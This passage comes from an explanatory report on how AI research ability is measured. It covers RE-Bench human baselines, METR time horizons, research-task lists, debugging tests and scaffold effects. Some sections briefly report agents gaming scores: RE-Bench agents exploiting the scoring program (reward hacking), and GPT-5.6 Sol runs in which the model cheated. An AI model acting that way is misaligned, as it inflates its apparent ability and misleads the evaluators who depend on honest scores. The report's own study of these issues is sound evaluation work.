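Totals added up in this way compare effort, not how soon the result would be ready. Sixteen agents working in parallel can finish 32 hours of work in two hours, and four people can finish the same amount in one eight-hour day.

### Why extra hours helped people more

The experts' gains between two and eight hours came from working continuously. A person who has spent the morning on a problem understands the code and remembers which ideas failed, and can use that knowledge in the afternoon. An agent that makes sixteen separate two-hour attempts loses this knowledge after each one unless someone passes on its notes, and it has to read the instructions again every time.

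Longer runs would not clearly have helped the agents of that period. In PaperBench, for example, o1 barely improved after the first hour. Repeated short attempts made some use of the extra time, but picking the best of many attempts brings smaller and smaller gains. If an agent's scores on two-hour attempts follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the best of four attempts will average about 0.51 and the best of sixteen about 0.65. The first six extra hours add 0.21, and the next 24 add only 0.14.

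The step from eight to 32 hours has a different explanation, because the human score at 32 hours is also the best of several attempts. Expert results varied widely, with 18% of attempts scoring zero and 24% matching or beating the reference solution. If four attempts were independent and each had that 24% chance, the chance that at least one would match or beat the reference solution would be 1 − 0.76⁴, or about 67%. Four experts are also likely to try different approaches, whereas repeated attempts by one model may follow much the same plan, in which case picking the best of them gains less.

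The 32-hour result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how well experts do when they work on a task for a long time. It shows that the best of four expert attempts scored higher than the best of many agent attempts. One expert working for 32 hours might do better than the best of four because she would keep learning, or worse if she committed to a bad idea on the first day.

### Time allowed and time required

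RE-Bench compares the scores that AI systems and human experts reach within a fixed time. Anthropic instead chose a fixed result, making its training code 4 times faster, and estimated that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach it. People often treat the two measurements as the same, for example by calling a RE-Bench problem an eight-hour task when eight hours is the time the human experts were allowed.

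Experts usually need more than eight hours to reach the reference solution, since 76% of their eight-hour attempts ended without reaching it. How much longer they need is unknown because the attempts stopped at eight hours. Averaging the times of only the successful attempts underestimates the time required because it leaves out the slowest people. The measured time also depends on which score counts as success, since an expert may make a useful improvement in an hour and spend the other seven on small refinements. METR's time horizons describe AI systems by the length of task they can complete, so they depend on how long experts need.

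Agents also sometimes stop before their time runs out, as both did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A person who stops early has usually decided that more work isn't worth the effort. Those agents had been told to use their remaining time, so their stopping early is better evidence of how badly they judged their progress than of how long the work needed.

### Later models on the same problems

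On the scale where the reference solution scores 1, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 in November 2025 and that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a mode that lets it reason for longer, averaged 1.27 in February 2026. Both averages are for a 32-hour budget, and the November tests covered only the five of seven environments that don't need internet access. A model can average above 1 without beating the reference solution in every environment. If Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2 on the fine-tuning program, as the company's description suggests, an average of 1.27 over five environments would leave an average of 1.09 for the other four.

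Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table compiled from run logs that METR released, gives the share of attempts that each model passed:

| Model | Share of attempts passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The table doesn't give the passing score, so a pass may be easier than matching the reference solution. Pass rates also don't rise with every release. GPT-5.3-Codex, from early 2026, passed 25% of attempts, a lower rate than the older GPT-5.

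Gemini 3 Pro's results depend heavily on how its attempts are counted. It passed about a third of its individual attempts but beat the reference solution on average when the evaluators took the best of sixteen. An agent with a 35% chance of passing each attempt would pass at least once in sixteen attempts 99.9% of the time, though the real chance would be lower on problems much harder for the model than the rest. Agents have also sometimes raised their RE-Bench scores by exploiting the scoring program (reward hacking), so some high scores may overstate what a model can do.

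Agents have almost certainly overtaken the experts at eight hours. They were only slightly behind in the original study, and the share of their attempts that pass has since risen from a few per cent to almost all. The comparison at 32 hours is less clear. The best of four experts should match or beat the reference solution about two-thirds of the time, so the human average is probably near 1. It could be higher than 1.27, because some experts scored well above the reference solution on some problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be ahead of the experts or roughly level with them. Developers have since released stronger models, and a higher average from one of them would show that agents have overtaken the experts in the original study at 32 hours too.

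We don't yet know how agents compare with people who work on a problem for days. Prime Intellect's August 2026 speedrun suggests that newer agents use long periods much better than the models of 2024 did, since Claude Fable 5 was still improving its program after more than a week. But no group of experts has worked on the same problem from the same starting program for a week, so there are no human results over time to compare with the agent's. People may now overtake agents after several days rather than a few hours, or they may no longer overtake them at all on problems like these.

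### What makes a comparison fair

Evaluators often say that a model has reached "human level" without giving much detail about the humans. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, 2025) reviews 113 human baselines from tests of AI models and finds shortcomings in how evaluators collected them. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist of what to report so that readers can judge what a comparison means.

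The comparison depends partly on how familiar the human experts were with the problem. RE-Bench's experts had never seen the code, which favours agents, because an agent can read a large program in minutes. An engineer at an AI company usually works on code she knows well, so her real advantage over an agent may be larger than the test suggests. Later models may have had the advantage of familiarity, because METR has published material from the test that could have been in their training data. Evaluators can keep the problems secret to prevent this, but then outsiders can't check the test.

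The AI system and the human experts must also have the same processors. On the fine-tuning program, a faster processor cuts the running time even when the ideas are no better, and on most other problems it allows more experiments in the same time. Where training runs take up most of the day, the number of processors may matter more than whether a human or an AI system is using them.

Whether human experts should be allowed AI tools depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To measure what people can do unaided, she has to ban the tools and enforce the ban. To learn whether an agent could replace current working practice, she should let people use their normal tools, which now include AI agents. This second kind of baseline goes out of date with every new model. An expert who could run Claude Opus 4.6 would start from almost the same score as the agent alone, and the test would measure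 what she could add to it. The human scores in RE-Bench date from 2024, when AI tools could add much less.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide which human score to use. Suppose nine experts spend eight hours each on the image classifier and get these normalized scores:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.8.

Their average is 0.6. An agent attempts the same problem nine times, with an average of 0.9 and a best score of 1.2. All four of these comparisons are correct:

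| | Agent's average (0.9) | Agent's best (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average (0.6) | Agent scores 1.5 times as high | Agent scores 2 times as high |
| Best expert (1.8) | Agent scores half as high | Agent scores two-thirds as high |

A developer could claim that the agent is twice as good as human experts, and a critic could reply that it is half as good. The best human score also depends on how many people took part. If the evaluator had recruited only three of these nine experts at random, the best of the three would have scored about 1.14 on average, which is lower than the agent's best attempt. The experts' average score doesn't have this bias, though it would vary a lot with only three people.

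The average human score is the right comparison for an employer who would otherwise give the job to whichever engineer is free. The best human score is closer to the real alternative for an employer who can pick their strongest engineer, or ask several people and keep the best result, provided that the agent also gets several attempts and the total cost is about the same for both.

Google DeepMind's safety policy sets a higher standard than either. Its threshold for automated AI research is a model that can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI, at a comparable total cost. The company uses RE-Bench as an early warning, reasoning that the test covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. It sets the warning level above the reference solution's score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average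 of 1.27 was below that level.

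## How long a task can AI systems complete?

RE-Bench compares the scores that people and agents reach in a fixed number of hours. METR's best-known measurement is instead the length of task at which an agent reaches a fixed success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The hours describe how hard the task is for a person, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

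### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues drew their tasks from RE-Bench, a larger collection of software tasks called HCAST, and a new set of 66 shorter tasks. The version of the suite that METR has used since January 2026 has 228 tasks. They cover machine learning, software engineering and cybersecurity, and at most 3% of them can come from RE-Bench, which has only seven environments. The horizon therefore measures technical computer work in general more than machine learning research.

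As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, the procedure goes like this:

1. Skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
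2. METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and repair faults that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Programs and human reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

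The curve runs against the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. Its formula can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp[*k* (ln *t* − ln *h*)]),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly one half.

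On the older 170-task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so *k* = ln 4 / (ln 289 − ln 27) = 0.585, with times in minutes. The formula then gives the chance for any other length:

| Length of task for a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
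| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

METR published only the rows for 50% and 80%, and the other chances were calculated from those two horizons. The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by a third, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours still has about a one-in-three chance on a 16-hour task.

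The estimated chance of success on long tasks depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, the chance of success on a 16-hour task would be 10%, compared with 33% on METR's curve. The 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR's curve gives, so a simple half-life fits this AI model badly.

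The curve also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon on the older suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who keeps giving such an agent the same kind of task may therefore see it nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

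### How fast the horizon has grown

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and carried over to real work, AI systems would, within five years, be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. That date depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes six and a half doublings, which is almost four years at seven months each and just over two years at four months each.

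In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite and estimated the doubling times again:

| Models included | Doubling time, older suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, newer suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, in part because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, growth looks faster on the newer suite because the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes most of the change to the choice of tasks and to chance, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. The speed-up since 2024 appears on both suites, but its exact size depends on which tasks METR happened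 to include.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are too high.

A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. If this is right, recent doublings took more improvement than early ones.

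Some of the uncertainty comes from the measurements of how long the tasks take people. METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, and they rose by 28–47%. If the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.5 on the newer suite, the published horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, and an error of up to that size would put it anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours.

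The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too. But if stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The reanalysis also needs checking, because it is a blog post and AI wrote most of its code.

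### Running out of long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five tasks in the suite reach 16 hours. Once an agent solves nearly all the shorter tasks, its time horizon depends on a handful of long tasks whose human times are mostly estimates.

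Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she concludes that her forecast was much too low but warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

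In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A later model listed as "at least 16 hours" could therefore be much stronger than Mythos without the chart showing it.

METR's June 2026 post gives GPT-5.6 Sol time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program. The horizon is longer if those runs count as successes rather than failures. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of growth at one doubling every four months. METR called its figures for the model not robust, and a chart that includes one of them should include all three.

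METR then turned to harder tests. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September on five tasks chosen to show its effect on AI research, including a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon measurements. The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

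Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That doubling time is between the 89 and 131 days in METR's January table. The figures are second-hand and come from a different set of tasks, so the longer doubling time than 89 days doesn't show that progress has slowed.

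### Long tasks and open-ended tasks

METR's original method needs tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Translating a large program into another language might take an engineer a week, but it meets these requirements because the specification is complete and tests can check the result. Deciding what to try next on the image classifier does not, even though it might take an experienced researcher only an hour, because no program can check whether she chose well. AI developers can also train models on tasks that programs can score, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The time horizon may therefore grow fastest on the kind of work in METR's task suite.

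METR accepts much of this criticism. It says its tasks are "much 'cleaner'" than most paid work, that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

METR responds more persuasively to the objection that long tasks might just be many short ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

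Like the experts in RE-Bench, the people whose work METR times lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Its human times are probably longer than an expert in the job would need, though leaving out failed attempts makes them shorter.

The November update includes more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The staff found none of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if an evaluation can pass the bar without being useful to METR. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such open-ended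 work to remain hard to establish because the scores depend on people's opinions.

### What a 50% success rate is worth

An agent that fails half the time can still save a person a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose it takes ten minutes to run the tests on a change that would have taken her five hours to write. She loses ten minutes when the agent fails and saves almost five hours when it succeeds. If she has to reread every line to find out whether the change is right, checking may take most of the time the agent saved.

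When each step of a project depends on the one before, an agent is less likely to complete the project as the number of steps grows. If a project needs ten steps in a row and the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the project without help about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, the chance is about one in a thousand.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it says has grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizon. The similar growth rates support a forecast of when reliable agents will arrive, but the 80% horizon is much shorter at any given date. For Opus 4.5, it was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

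METR says it does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is not very informative about the model because the curve's slope comes from much longer tasks and from success rates well below 99%.

Horizons appear to be much shorter on real work at AI companies than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools) and about nine minutes for Google. It puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks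 at about four hours.

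## Which parts of research can AI systems do, and can they find mistakes?

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of AI research work, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The tests included debugging research systems, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. The 16-point gain could come from improvement on all of these tasks or a large improvement on just one.

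Two AI agents with the same average score across the stages of research can differ greatly in how useful they are as assistants. Suppose a project has six stages. Agent A succeeds 60% of the time at each, while agent B succeeds 90% of the time at four and never at the other two, so both average 60%. If a project needs every stage to succeed, and success at one stage doesn't affect the others, A completes a project alone about 5% of the time (0.6⁶) and B never does. But if a researcher reliably does B's two weak stages herself, B completes the other four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), compared with 13% for A (0.6⁴).

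### A list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of the tasks that make up AI research, so that people can see which ones a test covers. O\*NET is a US government database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks, and economists use it to estimate how AI might affect each job. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

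The Epoch AI team compiled its own list of tasks from published literature and brainstorming. It split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times. The list has more than 60 tasks in six categories, which a summary by Envisioning gives as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In the image classifier project, choosing to test mirrored photographs belongs under decide, and judging whether the half-point gain is real belongs under analyze. Each category is much larger at an AI company, where the run category includes, for example, watching training runs for problems, repairing large clusters of processors and keeping finished models available to customers.

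The team also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request and a person supervises. The team acknowledges that these ratings are its own opinions. Counting the automated tasks would also be a crude measure of progress, because some tasks matter far more than others and a few may disappear. For example, AI systems that share information directly may never need to write a memo. Epoch AI adds that a list based on how people work would miss a new and completely different way of doing research.

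The list is still useful for finding gaps in existing tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's capabilities and safety, describes five tests of AI research ability: debugging, writing fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips, training a small language model efficiently, post-training small models, and competing in Kaggle-style contests. All five involve building, running or analysing, and none requires the model to decide what is worth studying.

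### Proposing ideas and predicting results

To score a research idea, an evaluator has to ask for opinions or run the experiment. Opinions are unreliable, as the novelty ratings in MLRC-Bench showed, and experiments are expensive. But a shortage of ideas doesn't seem to be holding researchers back. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with its strongest models, now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue. Predicting which ideas will work is therefore a scarcer skill than generating them, and it is easier to test.

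*AI Research Preference Models*, by researchers at Meta and Oxford, tested whether a language model could pick which of two programs led to the better final result, counting any later improvements to each program. The test used 1,000 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for 40 machine learning tasks. Both programs in a pair were changes to the same earlier version. The model read the two programs, the plans behind them and the scores of earlier attempts. In some versions of the test, an agent could also run small trial experiments before the choice.

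| How the choice was made | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| One model reading the programs (range for three models) | 65–67% |
| A model that weighs the reasoning of all three | 69% |
| Trial experiments for up to 5 minutes | 79% |
| Trial experiments for up to 30 minutes | 83% |
| Trial experiments for up to 4 hours | 84% |

Five minutes of trials helped far more than extra opinions did. The trials were simplified versions of the real training. Trials on all of the data predicted better than trials on a sample. Trials without data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the data such as mirrored photographs, predicted worse because the full programs often depended on it.

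Real choices are probably harder than these. The researchers removed pairs with nearly equal results, and they asked only for comparisons because the models had been unreliable at predicting exact scores. The correct answers are also slightly biased toward programs with good early scores, which received more follow-up work in the original runs and so had more chances to lead to the best result.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used a language model's predictions in place of real experiments when training research agents, which made training three to four times faster. The predictions can be consistently too high or too low, and more training doesn't remove this error, so the team ran real experiments for about a tenth of the groups of attempts and used the results to correct the predictions.

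### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested a similar choice in its researchers' own work. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher's next step sidetracked the session. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual step was better.

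Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so these results don't mean that Mythos has better judgement than the company's researchers. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

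If every decision in a research session were either a detour or a strong step, Mythos would win more than half of them only if more than two-thirds were detours (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Researchers probably don't take detours that often. This calculation is rough, since the 20% describes the models together and many real decisions are neither detours nor strong steps.

Hindsight is another problem with the judging, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. When the researcher's choice was a detour that failed, a plausible suggestion that would also have failed could still beat it. Among the strong steps, hindsight favours the researcher. The judge was also a Claude model and might prefer Claude's suggestions, though the 20% shows that it doesn't always do so.

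Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and uses the researchers' choices as a fixed standard for comparing models. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of how the models compare, because they all faced the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Research also involves working out why an experiment went wrong. In early 2026, OpenAI tested this with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems from its own research and engineering that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model received the code and the records of the affected runs, and had to explain, for example, why a system had suddenly got worse or why the measurements from a training run looked strange.

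Scores were very low. The best result in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 8.33%, or fewer than two problems out of 20, by GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 4.16%, less than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini at 7.5%. With only 20 problems, this difference may be due to chance.

OpenAI later reviewed the test and found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The scores therefore understated the models' debugging ability, though OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were faulty.

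The replacement uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which experienced researchers had taken hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this is a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level that would indicate "High" capability, which its safety policy defines as matching a good mid-career research engineer. The jump from 8% to 78% doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the two tests have different problems and the older one was partly broken.

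Both tests start from a problem that researchers had already noticed. A researcher who sees a crash or a strange measurement knows that something is wrong, and often roughly where.

### An error that improves the score

Some errors give no such warning. Suppose the researcher has 10,000 photographs. She makes a mirrored copy of each, shuffles all 20,000 pictures and sets aside 4,000 at random as a test set. About 80% of the test pictures now have their mirror image among the 16,000 training pictures, so the classifier has in effect already trained on them.

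Say it correctly sorts 99% of the test pictures whose mirror image it trained on, but only 80% of genuinely new photographs. Her test then reports

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 80% = 95.2%.

Without mirrored copies, the classifier scored 79.5%, so mirroring seems to add almost 16 points when it really adds half a point.

Nothing about the run looks wrong. The code doesn't crash, and repeating the run gives about 95% again because it repeats the mistake. Researchers often look for a large gap between accuracy on the training data and on the test data, which suggests that a program has memorised its examples. Here the leak raises test accuracy from 80% to 95%, close to the 99% training accuracy, so that warning sign disappears too.

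She could find the error by scoring the test pictures that have a mirrored twin separately from those that don't, by trying the classifier on new photographs, or by reading her code and noticing that it makes the copies before it sets aside the test pictures. But she would have to suspect the result first, and she has little reason to when the score is good. In a competition, the organisers' hidden photographs would expose the mistake, but nobody has a second test set in an ordinary study.

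A test of whether an AI system can find such errors must not reveal that anything is wrong. Six tasks in OpenAI's debugging test come close to this. The system isn't told what to look for, and has to rediscover a model's misbehaviour or a faulty training environment that OpenAI's researchers had found in real experiments. Astra's overall score of 78.05% doesn't show how it did on these six tasks.

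An evaluator also needs to include sound experiments, because a system that flags every experiment would find every error. Suppose 10 of 100 experiments contain a silent error. A reviewer that catches eight of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the sound experiments raises 17 alarms, nine of them false. If it wrongly flags only one in a hundred sound experiments, about one alarm in ten is false. It catches eight errors either way, but in the first case researchers would soon stop taking its alarms seriously.

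An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic checked past incidents on claude.ai, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before release. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them is useful. But Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged, and bugs serious enough to cause an incident are different from errors that make a research result look better.

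### Do the parts add up?

The preference-model team also built its method into a complete research agent. The agent worked on the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks for 24 hours each. At each step, it wrote 15 candidate changes and ran only one. Scores are scaled so that a published record counts as 1.

| How the agent chose among its candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates | 0.711 |
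| Small trial experiments at most steps | 0.729 |
| Always the best candidate on the agent's own validation data | 0.748 |
| Always the best candidate on the hidden test data | 0.759 |

The last two rows show the most that better choices could add. The team ran all 15 candidates at every step without counting the extra time, which a real agent couldn't ignore. Even then, the score rose by only 0.075 and stayed about 0.24 below the published records. Most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps the quality of the candidates. Better choices did save time, since the agent that read its candidates took about 15 hours to match the score that the random one reached in 24. All of these runs used one fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a stronger model might benefit more or less from choosing well.

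Strength in one part of research can make weakness in another more harmful. For example, running experiments faster can produce a worse result if an agent can't recognise errors that raise its score. An agent that keeps whichever program scores highest will prefer the classifier with the leaked photographs to any real improvement, because 95% is higher than 80%. The more programs it tries, the more likely it is to write one with such a leak, and every later version will build on that program.

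The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a related problem. They were skilled at engineering, but that didn't help them tell which of their reviewer's objections were fatal.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

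## How much do the tools, the effort and the money spent change the result?

The six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees might have done better with different software around them or more money to spend. Chen and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5, on the 20 PaperBench papers with three scaffolds. Only the scaffold changed:

| Scaffold | Average score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
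| Basic | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| Iterative, which stops the agent from finishing early | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| AiScientist, the team's own system | 33.7% | $12.20 |

In 2025, the iterative scaffold raised o1's score by 11 points. With GLM-5, it cost eleven times as much as the basic scaffold and did not improve the score, perhaps because the newer model was less likely to stop early.

The differences were larger on the easier Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench Lite. GLM-5 won a medal in 35% of attempts with AIDE and in 82% with AiScientist, while GPT-5.5 won one in 68% with Codex. Whether GPT-5.5 scores above or below GLM-5 therefore depends on GLM-5's scaffold, because a score reflects the model, scaffold and budget together.

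### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, for example by improving the prompts and tools or allowing more attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the evaluator's score and what a determined user could get from the same model. This gap can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

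Nobody can measure exactly how far a model's score falls below what it could achieve, because nobody knows how well it would do with the best possible scaffold. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low score may only be the result of poor tools. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some agent tasks, better elicitation changed the results much more than switching to another version of the model. A company that tests a new model with a weak scaffold could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is below a danger threshold in the company's safety policy.

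Evaluators can also overestimate a system by tuning its scaffold on the test's own tasks, since the scaffold may then do better on those tasks than on tasks users would give it. To avoid this, METR chooses its scaffolds using separate practice tasks.

It is unclear whether the scaffold matters less as models improve. On one coding test covered in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The newer models may need less help, or the test may leave them little room to improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a comparison of ten models in which the stronger ones gained less from a better scaffold when fixing reported bugs, but more on open-ended work in a software project, which is closer to machine learning research.

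Studies also disagree about whether a ranking of models holds when the scaffold changes. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations of model and scaffold in which rankings reversed, while *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites one of more than 70 in which the scores shifted but the order stayed the same. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) suggests that results might vary because a scaffold that catches a certain kind of error helps models that often make that error but does little for others.

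### Six strategies with the same tools

Scaffolds usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected the result. *FML-bench*, published in May 2026, compared six agents that used the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and program for running experiments, and differed only in their strategy for deciding what to try next. Each agent attempted 18 tasks three times, for 324 runs in total. The tasks came from ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and learning from little data. Agents started from a published method's code and had 100 experiments to improve it.

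| Agent | Strategy | Average improvement | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | Search a tree of versions in four stages and keep a journal | 0.193 | 1.4 million |
| Autoresearch | Keep a change only if it raises the score | 0.192 | 1.7 million |
| AIDE | Improve the best version or repair a failed one | 0.178 | 1.7 million |
| OpenEvolve | Maintain a varied population of programs | 0.151 | 0.9 million |
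| AI Scientist (first version) | List ideas at the start and try each separately | 0.132 | 2.3 million |
| AIRA | Search a tree, balancing promising versions against neglected ones | 0.132 | 1.1 million |

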